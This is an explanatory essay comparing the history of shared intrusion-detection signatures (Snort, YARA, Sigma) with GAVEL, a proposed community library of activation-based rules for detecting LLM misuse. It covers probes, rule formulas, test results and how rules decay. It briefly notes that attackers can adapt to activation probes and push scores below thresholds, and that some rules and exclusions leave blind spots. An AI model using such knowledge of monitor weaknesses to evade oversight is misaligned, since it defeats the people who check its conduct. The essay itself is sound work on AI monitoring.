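# What the history of intrusion detection signatures predicts for shared activation rule libraries

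## What signature rules are and why activation monitoring borrowed them

In computer security, a signature is a stored pattern that identifies a known attack or piece of malware in a file, network traffic or a log. Defenders have written signatures since the late 1980s, and for decades they have also shared them, so that many organisations can download a signature that one has worked out. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan et al., 2026) proposed the same arrangement for large language models, with rules that match activations, the numbers a model computes internally, instead of bytes or log lines. The older libraries have a long record, some of it poor, which a community library of activation rules may or may not repeat.

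### From virus scanners to shared libraries

Signatures began with antivirus software. Kephart, Sorkin and colleagues, in *Fighting Computer Viruses*, date the first well-documented outbreak to October 1987, when the "Brain" virus appeared on several dozen diskettes at the University of Delaware. Early viruses were easy to catch because they copied themselves byte for byte. According to Nachenberg's *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* (1997), an analyst found a sequence of machine instructions that was unique to a new virus and present in every infected file, then added that sequence to the scanner, which searched each program on the computer for it. Kephart and colleagues at IBM put the typical length of these sequences at 16 to 30 bytes, out of the several thousand in a whole virus.

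The word "signature" has since taken on a broader meaning. NIST, the US standards agency, defines it in its glossary as any "recognizable, distinguishing pattern associated with an attack", and gives a string of bytes and a set of keystrokes as examples. In *Micro-Signatures*, Harang and Mell contrast signature detection with the field's other branch, anomaly detection, which flags departures from a learned model of normal activity.

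Network intrusion detection applies signatures to traffic. In the late 1990s, a commercial system for this cost at least thousands of dollars and sometimes hundreds of thousands. Snort was free and about 100 kilobytes compressed. Roesch (1999), in *Snort*, recommended it partly for speed, because users could write their own signatures when a new attack appeared and vendors were slow to issue them. Users released rules for one set of attacks on Microsoft's web server within a few hours of the public disclosure, and rules for another attack the same day. Roesch also points readers to a "slowly growing library" of rules on his website and thanks users for adding to it. This is a shared library in its simplest form, a collection of detection rules that many organisations contribute to or download.

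YARA rules match patterns in files, much as Snort rules match patterns in network traffic. YARA's main author is Victor Alvarez, according to Gen's *Know your YARA rules series*, and its public history goes back to about 2008. VirusTotal, the malware-scanning service that maintains it, reported in *YARA is dead, long live YARA-X* (2024) that it was running tens of thousands of rules over millions of files. *Mining the YARA Ecosystem* (Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville, Hamdaqa and Chouchen, 2026) collected 8.4 million public rules from 1,853 repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub, though many of them are copies. VirusTotal has rewritten the YARA engine from scratch, and according to its *YARA-X 1.0.0* (2025), about 99 percent of old rules work unchanged in the new engine.

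Sigma rules cover logs, the records computers keep of events such as logins and program starts. Florian Roth and Thomas Patzke first released Sigma in 2017 (SOC Prime, *What Are SIGMA Rules*). Each log-search product had its own query language, so a rule written for one was useless in the next. A Sigma rule is written in a neutral text format, and a converter translates it into the language the user's product needs (Patzke 2024, *Lessons Learned from (almost) 8 Years of Sigma Development*). The project's main repository, run by SigmaHQ, now offers more than 3,000 rules, which volunteers review before release. Sigma is the nearest precedent for what Rozenfeld and colleagues have in mind, because in their scheme too the shared part is text that each user has to convert for a particular model.

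### One rule taken apart

The rule below follows one in Roesch's paper, with a different address range and message:

```
alert tcp any any -> 192.0.2.0/24 80
  (content: "/cgi-bin/phf"; msg: "Possible phf probe";)
```

It watches for requests to `phf`, a program on some web servers of the time that attackers went looking for.

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `alert` | Notify the administrator, then log the packet. (Other actions are `log` and `pass`, which drops the packet from consideration.) |
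| `tcp` | Consider only TCP, the protocol that carries web traffic. |
| `any any` | The packet may come from any address and any port. |
| `->` | The traffic runs from the sender on the left to the receiver on the right. |
| `192.0.2.0/24` | The receiver is one of the 256 addresses that start with 192.0.2, here the defended network. |
| `80` | The packet is bound for port 80, where web servers listen. |
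| `content` | The body of the packet contains this text. |
| `msg` | The alert carries this message. |

All the conditions must hold at once. The text `/cgi-bin/phf` is the signature; the whole line, with its conditions and its action, is the detection rule. ("Probe" in the message is network jargon for a scouting request. It has nothing to do with the classifiers described below.)

The rule is easy to read, but it doesn't test whether the server has `phf` installed or whether the request did any harm. An administrator who scans the network for `phf` sets off the same alarm as an intruder.

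Roesch warned that a rule restricted to one part of a packet may miss an exploit that has moved to another. More generally, Aickelin, Twycross and Hesketh-Roberts (2008) state in *Rule Generalisation using Snort* that a signature that describes a known attack exactly works poorly against variations on it, while a looser one raises more false alerts on legitimate traffic.

Roesch's method for writing these rules requires a copy of the attack. The rule writer obtains the exploit, runs it on a test network while Snort records the traffic, looks for something unique in the recording, and condenses that into a rule.

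A YARA rule lists strings and then gives a condition over them. In the YARA manual's example, the strings are a piece of text and a sequence of six bytes, and the condition is that either occurs in the file. Each string's name works as a true-or-false variable, and a rule can combine these variables with "and", "or" and "not". Activation rules keep this logic almost intact but replace the string search.

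### Activations and probes

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In models with seven or eight billion parameters, the list typically holds 3,000 to 8,000 numbers. People can seldom interpret a single activation, but the pattern across all of them varies with what the text is about and what the model is doing with it.

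A probe is a small classifier that learns to recognise a concept or behaviour from that pattern. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, explain how Google DeepMind builds one. Engineers run prompts with known labels, harmful or harmless, through the model and record the activations at a layer near the middle. The simplest probe then learns one weight for each number in the list. To score a new text of *n* tokens, it multiplies the activations *x* of each token by the weights *w*, adds up the products, and averages over the tokens:

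$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top}x_j$$

The alarm goes off if the score, after a fixed adjustment and rescaling, passes a chosen threshold. Analysts can't read the weights and argue about them as they can with the string `/cgi-bin/phf`.

The best reason to monitor a model's activations instead of its plain-text inputs and outputs is cost. A second language model that reads every conversation could double the expense of running the first, whereas a probe reuses numbers the first model has already computed. Kramár and colleagues tested both methods on prompts that asked for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending only the doubtful cases to Flash gave a lower error than using Flash alone, at roughly one fiftieth of the computing cost. Google has since deployed probes in the public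 versions of Gemini. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) also describes probes as having moved from research to production monitoring, with low cost as their appeal.

Rozenfeld and colleagues also argue that people can paraphrase or disguise a harmful request until a text filter misses it, while the activations still reflect how the model interprets the request. *Activation Monitoring*, which compared simple probes with strong text classifiers, offers some evidence for this. It found the probes competitive in accuracy and more robust to attempts to fool them. The two kinds of monitor also made uncorrelated errors, which is a good reason to run both. However, Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones until the team redesigned them, and their improvements did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted to the probe.

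There is also a ceiling in principle. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that a fixed model's activations are a deterministic function of its input. Write *O* for everything visible to the monitor, *A* for the activations and *Y* for the outcome it should predict. If *O* includes all that the model received, then

$$I(Y; A \mid O) = 0,$$

meaning that the activations carry no information about the outcome beyond what the text already carries. An ideal reader of the text could match any probe. Real readers are not ideal, and they cost money. The model has already done the expensive work of interpreting the text, and a probe picks up the result for almost nothing. That seems to me­rely practical minds a sufficient case for reading activations, but it is a narrower one than the idea that they expose intentions the text conceals.

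Rozenfeld and colleagues complain that the usual probe is trained on a broad collection of bad examples. One trained on hate speech will also fire on harmless talk about ethnic cultures. A company with its own policy must gather new data and retrain the probe, and when the probe fires, nobody can tell what triggered it. Adding rules like those in Snort and YARA seemed to solve these problems, because a person can state the condition, see which part of it matched, and share the rule with someone else.

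### What counts as a good detector

Each case a detector examines is either harmful or harmless, and the detector either fires or does not. Firing on a harmful case is a true positive, and firing on a harmless one is a false positive, or false alarm. Not firing on a harmful case is a false negative, or miss. Not firing on a harmless case is a true negative, which is by far the most common result in ordinary use.

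The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful cases on which the detector fires. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases on which it fires. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct. People often confuse FPR with precision, but when harmful cases are rare, most of a detector's alerts can be false even if its FPR is very low.

For a probe, all three depend on where the operator sets the threshold, but research papers often report the AUROC, which leaves the threshold out. The AUROC is the chance that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one. Gao shows that a probe with a high AUROC can still fail at a given threshold. The probe had to predict whether an AI agent would carry out instructions that an attacker had planted in a tool's output, and its AUROC was 0.92. With the threshold set in advance for a false-alarm budget of 5 percent,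 it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. The test fell two cases short of the minimum Gao had set beforehand, so the exact result deserves caution, but the probe was plainly not usable as an alarm at that threshold.

### Four recorded troubles and a test for the analogy

Rozenfeld and colleagues describe rule sharing in security as a success, and in many ways it was, but it has had four persistent problems. First, rules become less useful as threats and systems change, and Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville and colleagues found that many public YARA repositories behave more like static archives than maintained feeds. Second, attackers produce variants. Nachenberg describes polymorphic viruses, which look different in each infected file but do the same thing. Third, rules raise false alarms, which Aickelin and colleagues list among the standing problems of systems like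 Snort. Fourth, working rules arrive late, a delay Roesch was already trying to shorten in 1999.

The history of these four problems is informative about language models only where the original cause is also present in the new system. Both fields speak of rules, attacks and false positives, but shared terms don't show that the causes are the same.

Computer virology also shows how a borrowed analogy can mislead. Kephart and colleagues at IBM applied the mathematics of epidemics, in which the fate of a disease depends on how fast the sick infect others and how fast they die or recover. In the simplest model, a virus should either die out or become nearly universal unless the ratio of those rates is close to a critical value. But their statistics from several hundred thousand PCs showed that many viruses persisted at a low level for long periods. The model assumed that everyone was equally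 likely to meet everyone else, whereas people swapped software within small groups. Adding these groups to the model brought it closer to the data, but not close enough. The analogy was reasonable to try because computer viruses do replicate and spread, but it depended on an assumption about contact that the shared word "virus" had hidden.

Activation rules share the causes of some signature problems but not others. A polymorphic virus encrypts its body and generates a new decryption routine for each file it infects, so a scanner that searched for fixed bytes had none to find. A probe does not look for exact words, so it does not fail for that reason. Attackers may still find wordings that push the activations below the threshold, but that is a different mechanism and needs its own evidence. Update lag is a problem more likely to carry over. A Snort author needed a sample of the exploit,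 and the author of an activation rule must likewise first learn that a new kind of misuse exists. Nobody has measured how long that would take, because no community has yet maintained a library of activation rules for years. Any forecast of how such a library would age must therefore be inferred from causes like these.

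## How a shared library of activation rules works

Whether a library of activation rules ages like a library of signatures depends on what its members share and what each must build alone. In GAVEL, members share only text: names of behaviours, example sentences and logical formulas. Each organisation that runs a model then uses this text to train a detector for that model.

### The 23 cognitive elements

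The basic unit is the cognitive element (CE), a named behaviour, task or topic that a classifier can detect in a model's activations. Rozenfeld and colleagues defined 23 CEs in four groups for their experiments.

| Group | Elements |
|---|---|
| Directives to the user | c1 buy; c2 click or enter; c3 download or install; c4 go somewhere; c5 grant or approve; c6 provide or give; c7 send or transfer |
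| Tasks of the model | c8 create content; c9 build trust; c10 craft an SQL query |
| Behaviours of the model | c11 engage emotionally; c12 threaten; c13 spread hate speech; c14 masquerade as human; c15 sycophantic; c16 conspiratorial |
| Topics | c17 taxation; c18 incorrect SQL syntax; c19 electoral politics; c20 personal information; c21 payment tools; c22 LGBTQ+; c23 ethnoracial identity |

Elements apply to individual tokens, and a token can have none, one or several. A model that poses as a person while asking for a gift card could therefore show c14 and c21 on the same token.

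Each element has a definition about a line long. "Threaten" covers intimidation through physical harm, legal or tax consequences, or urgent escalation. "Incorrect SQL syntax" includes conditions that are always true, such as 1=1, which attackers insert into database queries. The list mistakenly gives "go somewhere" the same definition as "download or install". The team presumably knew what "go somewhere" meant, but someone who took the element from a shared library would have to work it out from the example sentences.

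Anyone who adds an element to the vocabulary must decide how specific to make it. If elements are too narrow, a rule against hate speech has to list every variety of it, and if they are too broad, they cause the same false alarms as the general misuse datasets that GAVEL was meant to replace. Rozenfeld and colleagues recommend starting from one concrete misuse, such as automating a financial phone scam, and naming the few activities and topics that make it up before writing the formula.

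### From example sentences to a classifier

Each element has an excitation dataset, a set of short texts that express it. The dataset for "threaten" would hold hundreds of sentences like "You will regret this unless you pay me." People can write these texts by hand, but the team used GPT-4.1 to generate theirs.

The simplest way to get activations from such a sentence is to feed it to the model and record what happens inside. Rozenfeld and colleagues found that this often gave activations only weakly related to the element. They got better results by giving the model a small job to do, with this prompt:

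```
Think about <element> while revising the following: <sentence>
```

They then record the activations of the tokens in the model's reply. Asking for a revision without naming the element worked less well.

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second network, the MLP, processes the result. GAVEL records the attention output. If $a_t^{(\ell)}$ is that output for token *t* at layer $\ell$, and each output is a list of *d* numbers, the detector joins the lists from a block of neighbouring layers $\Lambda$ end to end:

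$$r_t = \operatorname{concat}\left(\{a_t^{(\ell)}\}_{\ell \in \Lambda}\right), \qquad \text{length } D = |\Lambda|\, d$$

Layers 13 to 26 worked best for Mistral-7B, the small open-weight model in the main test. Each of these 14 layers produces 4,096 numbers per token, so every token yields a list of 57,344 numbers.

The team chose attention outputs after comparing them with MLP activations. Averaged over the nine kinds of misuse in the main test, detectors built on attention outputs caught 95.5 percent of harmful conversations, compared with 82.3 percent for detectors built on MLP activations. Much of that gap comes from racist content, where the attention detectors caught every conversation and the MLP detectors caught only 31 percent. Without that category, the averages are 95 and 89 percent. The stronger argument for attention outputs is their false positive rate on a set of benign data,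 which was 1 percent, compared with 20.4 percent for MLP activations.

The classifier is a small recurrent network, which reads a sequence in order and carries a memory forward. It has three layers of 256 units and reads five tokens at a time. The team trained it on 300 samples per element, keeping a fifth of them for validation. For each token, it gives one probability per element. These need not add up to one, so several can be high at once.

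Every training sample is labelled for exactly one element, which keeps the datasets separate and lets a contributor add a dataset without knowing the others. It also makes some labels wrong. The sentence quoted above is a threat that also presses someone to send money, but its label records only the threat. The classifier still learned to report elements together. In 54 percent of the dialogues the team analysed, more than one element passed its threshold on the same token.

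### The phishing rule at work

An activation rule pairs a logical formula over cognitive elements with an action. The nine rules in the experiments are short enough to print in full.

| Misuse | Formula |
|---|---|
| Phishing | c8 AND (c2 OR c6 OR c20) |
| SQL injection | c10 AND c18 |
| Reinforcing delusions | c16 AND (c11 OR c14 OR c15) |
| Anti-LGBTQ content | c8 AND c22 AND (c12 OR c13) |
| Election propaganda | c8 AND c19 |
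| Racist content | c8 AND c23 AND (c12 OR c13) |
| Tax-authority scam | c12 AND c17 |
| Romance scam | c11 AND (any of c1 to c7, or c21) AND (c9 OR c14) |
| E-commerce scam | c20 AND c21 AND (any of c1 to c7) |

Four of the nine depend on c8, "create content", so a bad batch of example sentences for that one element would disturb all four.

A formula needs true-or-false inputs, while the classifier produces a stream of probabilities. GAVEL bridges the two with a presence vector. At token *t* it looks back over a window of the last *N* tokens,

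$$W_t = \{\max(1,\, t-N+1), \dots, t\},$$

and sets $s_t[c] = 1$ if element *c* passed its threshold on any token in the window. In the experiments the window usually covered the whole conversation.

Suppose a user asks a model for an email telling a bank's customers that their accounts are locked and that they must follow a link and confirm their date of birth. The model starts to write it. The probabilities below are invented, and for simplicity every element has a threshold of 0.5.

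| Part of the email | c8 create content | c2 click | c6 provide | c20 personal information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject line and greeting | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| News that the account is locked | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Instruction to follow the link | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Request for a date of birth | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

After the greeting, c8 is present and the other three elements are absent, so the formula is 1 AND (0 OR 0 OR 0), which is false. The news about the locked account doesn't change this. The instruction to follow the link makes c2 present, so the formula becomes 1 AND (1 OR 0 OR 0), which is true, and the rule fires. If the rule's action is to stop the model, the model never asks for a date of birth.

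When a rule fires, GAVEL can stop the model, replace its output with a prepared response, or steer it by altering its activations directly. Rozenfeld and colleagues tested only whether rules fire when they should, because they considered these actions established techniques.

Read literally, the phishing rule covers much more than phishing. It matches an ordinary newsletter that invites customers to click through to a sale, because that is also created content with an instruction to click. It also matches a blog post on how to protect personal data, which combines c8 with c20. Whether the rule fires on either in practice depends on what the classifier has learned to count as each element.

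The paper also writes this rule inconsistently. For readability, GAVEL has a plain syntax modelled on Snort, Sigma and YARA, which software translates into the formula. The plain version of the phishing rule lists a directive to "grant", which is c5 in the vocabulary, but the formula has c6, "provide or give". The plain version also treats personal information as a directive, although the vocabulary lists it as a topic. Someone who copied the plain version would therefore install a slightly different rule from someone who copied the formula.

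The syntax includes NOT, so rules can have exclusions, which are conditions that prevent a rule from firing in a stated circumstance. None of the nine rules has one. With a window that covers the whole conversation, a single token that triggered the excluded element would prevent the rule from firing from then on. Shorter windows would reduce this problem, and the team suggests them but has not reported testing them.

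Operators who want something softer than yes or no can use a score. For a rule that requires all the elements in a set $C_R$, the score is the geometric mean of their probabilities:

$$S_R = \left(\prod_{c \in C_R} P(c)\right)^{1/|C_R|}$$

This formula covers only rules whose elements are all joined by AND. One could apply it to the phishing rule by combining c8's peak so far with the highest peak so far among the three alternatives. For the invented email, this gives a score of √(0.91 × 0.22) ≈ 0.45 after the second part and √(0.91 × 0.93) ≈ 0.92 after the third.

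Rozenfeld and colleagues chose the geometric mean because, they argue, the score drops steeply when any required element is missing, however high the others are. The drop is steep for short rules but shrinks as rules grow. If one element scores 0.05 and the rest score 0.95, the result is 0.22 for a rule with two elements, 0.36 with three and 0.53 with five. The published rules never need more than three elements at once, but if a community kept adding conditions to make its rules more precise, a missing element would lower the score less and less.

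### What members share and what each must build

Organisations can share the text half of GAVEL freely because it contains nothing specific to a model, but each organisation has to make the rest itself.

| Shared as text | Built by each model owner |
|---|---|
| Names and definitions of elements | The model's activations for each element |
| Excitation datasets | The choice of layers |
| Formulas and suggested actions | The trained classifier |
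| Sample conversations for setting thresholds | The thresholds themselves |

The last row on the left is optional. GAVEL doesn't need harmless examples to train its classifier, which Rozenfeld and colleagues count as an advantage, but it does need conversations to set its thresholds. The team used 50 harmful conversations from each misuse category and another 20 checked dialogues for each element. A contributor could publish such conversations with a rule. Otherwise, every model owner would have to write them.

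A Snort rule contains the test itself, such as a search for the string `/cgi-bin/phf`, so two administrators who run the same rule on the same traffic will see the same alerts. A Sigma rule must first be converted into another query language, but a person can check the conversion line by line. GAVEL needs a training run to turn the shared text of a rule into a working detector. Two companies could install the same phishing rule on different models, feed both the same conversation, and get an alert from only one, even though neither made a mistake. Comparing their copies of the rule would not explain the difference.

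The split also determines how quickly an owner can respond. A new formula over existing elements takes effect at once, which is what the team means by changing safeguards without retraining. A new element takes more work because the classifier has one output per element. The owner must run the new sentences through the model, retrain the classifier and set another threshold.

Any administrator could run Snort on their own network, but only an organisation with access to a model's activations can run GAVEL. This excludes the many companies that use someone else's model through an online service. They could still write rules and sentences, but they couldn't test them unless the provider did it for them or they ran an open-weight model of their own.

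### The main test

The nine rules above correspond to nine test categories. For each category, Rozenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 150 harmful conversations and 500 harmless ones on closely related subjects, and used GPT-5 to validate them. The harmless set for racism, for instance, contains questions about the culture and history of ethnic groups. Conversations have 7 to 18 exchanges because a scam may take a while to become apparent. In each category, they used 50 of the harmful conversations to set thresholds, which left 100 for testing.

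On Mistral-7B, GAVEL reached an average AUROC of 0.99. The table gives the averages for every method in the conference slides by Rozenfeld and colleagues. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of harmful conversations caught and the share of harmless ones not flagged, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | How it works | AUROC | Balanced accuracy | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | Rules over elements in activations | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
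| Activation classifier | Classifies activations by misuse category | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Checks text against a safety policy | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| RepBending | Trains the model to refuse | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.02 |
| OpenAI Moderator | Classifies text | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to break off harmful output | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| CAST | Measures activations along one direction per behaviour | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
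| Perspective | Scores text for toxicity | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| JBShield | Classifies activations as harmful | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.01 |

Several of these comparisons are uneven. Perspective looks for toxic language, so it is poorly suited to catching romance scammers, who are usually charming. RepBending and Circuit Breakers are not detectors, so the team asked the protected models to repeat a harmful prompt and counted a refusal as a detection.

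The activation classifier is the most important comparison because it reads the same kind of activations as GAVEL and differs mainly in using whole misuse categories instead of elements. Its AUROC is nearly as high as GAVEL's, but it fired on 35 percent of the harmless conversations related to phishing and 12 percent of those related to elections, while GAVEL fired on 0 and 2 percent. This is decent evidence that breaking a misuse into parts reduces false alarms. The evidence would be better if the classifier had also been trained on harmless look-alikes. Its training set was 9,000 malicious dialogues, a thousand for each category, which gave it little chance to learn what separates malicious phishing dialogues from innocent ones.

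Rozenfeld and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the conversations along with the definitions behind the rules. On undisguised text, GPT-4 and the rules each had an average true positive rate of 0.94. GPT-4 raised more false alarms, mostly because it flagged 30 percent of the harmless conversations about elections. Without the definitions, it flagged none of them, but it caught 66 percent of the propaganda, down from 85 percent.

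The election rule, c8 AND c19, covers created content about electoral politics. Read literally, it may well include innocent writing about elections, but GAVEL used the same rule and flagged only 1 percent of such writing. One explanation is that the classifier learned a narrower meaning of "create content" from the example sentences than the words suggest. If so, the detector is better than its formula, but a person who reads the formula does not know exactly what it detects. The published results don't show whether this explanation is correct.

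In one test conversation, a user asks an assistant harmless SQL questions about grouping, joins and slow queries. The team reports that every other method flagged the conversation, but GAVEL did not. The team suspects the other methods were triggered by a remark that a certain query "might return arbitrary results", which sounds like a security problem. GAVEL's rule also requires the model to write malformed SQL, and the assistant's queries were correct.

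The paper's false positive rates for GAVEL are inconsistent. For e-commerce scams, the rate is 0.00 in the main results, 0.04 in the comparison with GPT-4, and 0.14 in the comparison of attention outputs with MLP activations, though all three appear to use the same kinds of conversation. On 500 harmless conversations, a rate of 0.14 means 70 false alarms, while 0.00 means almost none. The corresponding rates for racism are 0.00, 0.02 and 0.09. The paper doesn't explain the differences. Separate training runs or thresholds could produce them, and the last comparison is described as using a slightly different range of layers, 13 to 27. If settings like these are the cause, one team using the same model and rules got quite different false positive rates by changing only the local half. Until the differences are explained, 0.00 is best read as GAVEL's result under favourable settings.

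The test also favors GAVEL in a way that is harder to measure, because the same model, GPT-4.1, wrote the sentences that trained the classifier, the conversations that set the thresholds and the conversations that tested the result. With automatically generated rules, GAVEL caught between 76 and 98 percent of harmful cases in samples from three outside benchmarks, but the team reported no false positive rates for those samples. None of the test material has come from real scammers, who have their own habits and make spelling mistakes.

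GAVEL adds little computing overhead. On one professional graphics card, Mistral-7B took 31.8 milliseconds per token, and GAVEL added 0.21 milliseconds, or about 0.7 percent. The classifier used roughly 150 megabytes of the card's memory. These figures are for 23 elements. A large library would need more outputs and probably a bigger classifier, though the logical formulas take almost no computation to evaluate.

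### The case for sharing, and the charge of rigidity

In their slides, Rozenfeld and colleagues argue for a community library to close a "collaboration gap", in which everyone wastes effort working on the same safety problems in isolation, with no shared misuse data or threat intelligence. With a shared library, a newcomer would take an existing rule set, edit it to fit local policy, and contribute improvements. The slides show public and private collections with entries such as "Gov. Standard v1.0" and "Assistant Policy v2.1", so the team evidently expects regulators and companies to publish numbered versions.

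The proposal has other support besides the precedent. Excitation datasets are tedious to make but easy to copy, and an element such as "threaten" is useful in many rules. The nine formulas already reuse elements heavily. Sharing elements also lets organisations forbid different things. A newspaper and a bank could share the element "electoral politics" while only the bank stopped its assistant from writing about elections. A single general classifier for harmful content cannot easily accommodate both.

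One objection is that Boolean formulas are too rigid to capture a neural network's blurred internal states. Rozenfeld and colleagues reply that having to spell out a violation is a strength, because high-stakes uses need definitions that people can inspect and audit. They add that automation and sharing can keep the work manageable, and that users can choose the rules that suit them. They also say that GAVEL need not catch everything, because it can run alongside other safeguards.

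The reply is more persuasive about the formula than about the elements it combines. When a rule fires, an operator can see which elements were present and on which tokens, which is a real gain over a bare "hate speech" alert. But although the formula defines exactly how the elements combine, each element is still a learned probability cut off at a threshold, and is no easier to audit than any other probe.

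Boolean logic also leaves out the relations between elements. Suppose a customer pastes in a suspicious email and asks for an explanation, and the assistant replies that the sender is telling readers to click a link and give their date of birth. Content creation, clicking and personal information may all appear, just as they do when the assistant writes the scam itself. A Boolean formula can't express who is instructing whom, or that an instruction is being quoted, so the distinction depends on the classifier learning to tell an instruction from a report of one. The current rules ignore the order in which elements appear, but the team expects its language to grow as security rule languages did, from static patterns to rules that follow a sequence of events.

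### What exists now

So far, the library consists of an initial vocabulary and set of rules from one research group. Rozenfeld and colleagues presented GAVEL at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference, and released the vocabulary and rules along with their code, datasets, and GAVEL Studio, an interactive tool for writing and managing rules.

The work has also reached security professionals, who have the most experience maintaining such collections. In July, SC Media reported in *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* that the researchers would present the method at Black Hat USA 2026, a security conference scheduled for 1 to 6 August in Las Vegas. SC Media described GAVEL as still a research project.

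Neither the team's publications nor the press coverage names an outside contributor or a company that uses the rules to protect a working product. Outsiders may have made small contributions to the code repository, since these could easily go unreported. But there is no public record of a second group maintaining a rule, correcting someone else's example sentences or retiring an element that had stopped working.

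## How shared rules fall out of date

Rule rot is a rule's loss of usefulness over time, and it can happen whether or not anyone edits the rule. Some authors publish a rule and never update it. Maintainers who remain active keep adding exclusions and seldom remove any, which narrows the rules. Libraries also grow, because adding a rule is easy and nobody can be sure that an old one has become useless. Abandonment, narrowing and growth have different causes, so a library of activation rules could have one of these problems without another.

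### Abandoned after publication

Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville and colleagues conducted the largest study of abandonment, cloning all the repositories that GitHub listed under the YARA language in July 2025. Half of the 1,853 repositories had gone 782 days or more without a change, and only 30.7 percent had changed in the previous year. These figures include personal experiments and copies of other people's repositories, so the typical repository in the study may not be one that a company relies on.

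Most of the 8.4 million rules are duplicates. The team used fuzzy hashing, which gives similar texts similar fingerprints, to group rules that differ only in details such as formatting or variable names, and found about 94,400 distinct rules. People reuse a YARA rule by copying the file into their own repository, whereas a programmer who reuses a software package usually declares a dependency on it and can pull in later fixes. When a YARA rule's author corrects it, the copies stay as they were.

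People also copy rules late. The study measures "technical lag", the time between a rule's first appearance and its adoption by another repository. The median was 1,525 days, or about 4.2 years. This shows that people keep stocking new collections with old rules. It doesn't measure how long defenders had to wait for protection. If someone starts a collection in 2024 and fills it with rules from 2016, the lag is eight years, even though anyone could have downloaded those rules all along. One aggregator with over 2.4 million rules had an average lag of 3,021 days. Some vendors' feeds had no lag, but that is almost automatic for a vendor that publishes its own rules first.

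Ten authors, about 1.3 percent of those identified, wrote the rules that account for 80 percent of adoption, counted as appearances across repositories. Another 26.8 percent of distinct rules appear in only one repository. A library with hundreds of contributors can therefore depend on a handful of people. If one of them leaves, thousands of copies of a rule may remain in use though nobody remembers why it was written that way.

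The team compared two ways of judging quality, using the 14,595 rules that at least three repositories had adopted. A tool called yaraQA starts each rule at 100 points and deducts some for faults in its text, such as a missing description or a condition that can never be true. The mean score was 99.45. The team then ran the rules on malware and on harmless Windows files. One rule, which looks for a function that ordinary Windows programs import, gave 372 false positives. Another looks for base64, a common way of writing data as letters and digits. It gave 1,337 false positives and took 45.7 seconds to run. A rule that combined specific machine code with the structure of the file took 17.5 seconds and gave no false positives.

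The mismatch arises because yaraQA examines the rule but never runs it on a file. The base64 rule is valid YARA and finds what it describes, but what it describes is common in harmless software.

The evidence on missed malware is thinner. The study reports low recall (another name for the true positive rate) but gives no overall figure. It also left out rules that matched nothing, since their targets may have been missing from the sample. The sample size is unclear too, because the abstract gives 4,026 malicious and 2,000 harmless files, while the introduction gives 1,910 samples in all. The study shows convincingly that a rule can pass a text check and still be worthless, but it does not show how many of the shared rules are worthless.

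### Rules that never settle

Sigma is different, because volunteers actively maintain it. In *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories*, Long and Evans (2026) traced the full version histories of 6,859 rules, 4,204 from Sigma and 2,655 from a library published by the log-search company Splunk. In each library, the detection logic of about 56 percent of rules changed at least once. Among rules with three or more years of history, nearly a third had their logic changed more than two years after they were created.

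One Splunk rule is meant to detect attackers who use PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool, to move between machines. Its maintainers left its logic unchanged for ten quarters, then added a NOT clause to exclude SCCM, Microsoft's tool for installing software across a company, because SCCM kept setting off the rule.

Long and Evans had GPT-5 label the purpose of each revision. Of the rules whose logic had changed, 29.8 percent in Sigma and 26.2 percent in Splunk's library had some revisions that widened coverage and others that reduced false positives. These figures include rules that changed direction only once. Fewer rules went back and forth: 344 in Sigma and 159 in Splunk's library, or roughly 15 and 11 percent of the revised rules. At the end of the study, 58 percent of the Sigma group and 74 percent of the Splunk group were still changing direction.

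For example, the maintainers of a Splunk rule for new administrator accounts switched between two versions for years. The broad version grouped an account's creation with its promotion to administrator but raised an alert even if only one had occurred, which made it too noisy. The narrow version required both, so it could miss some cases.

False alarms also get faster attention. In Sigma, the median gap between revisions that reduced false positives was 32 days, compared with 125 days between revisions that widened coverage. This is probably because analysts see false alarms in their alert queues but usually don't see the attacks a rule missed.

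### One exclusion and the alert it removed

*The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and U, 2026) reanalysed the Sigma histories to track changes in exclusions. Over nine years, maintainers added exclusions in 1,642 revisions and removed them in 304. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions changed, 481 ended with a net gain and 37 with a net loss.

One of these rules watches for someone who deletes or disables the scheduled tasks that protect a Windows computer, such as those of Defender, Microsoft's antivirus program. In simplified form:

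```
selection: a scheduled task is deleted or disabled
           AND its name contains "Windows Defender" or "BitLocker" or ...
filter:    the name of the acting account ends in "$"
condition: selection AND NOT filter
```

The filter excludes events from accounts whose names end in a dollar sign, which marks a machine's account instead of a person's. Florian Roth added it in December 2022 because upgrades remove and restore Defender's tasks, which raised an alert every time. Windows also records actions by its own highly privileged system account under the machine's name, so the filter excludes those too.

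| Event | Alert before the change | Alert after it |
|---|---|---|
| An upgrade removes and restores a Defender task | Yes | No |
| An intruder deletes the task from an employee's account | Yes | Yes |
| An intruder with system privileges deletes the task | Yes | No |

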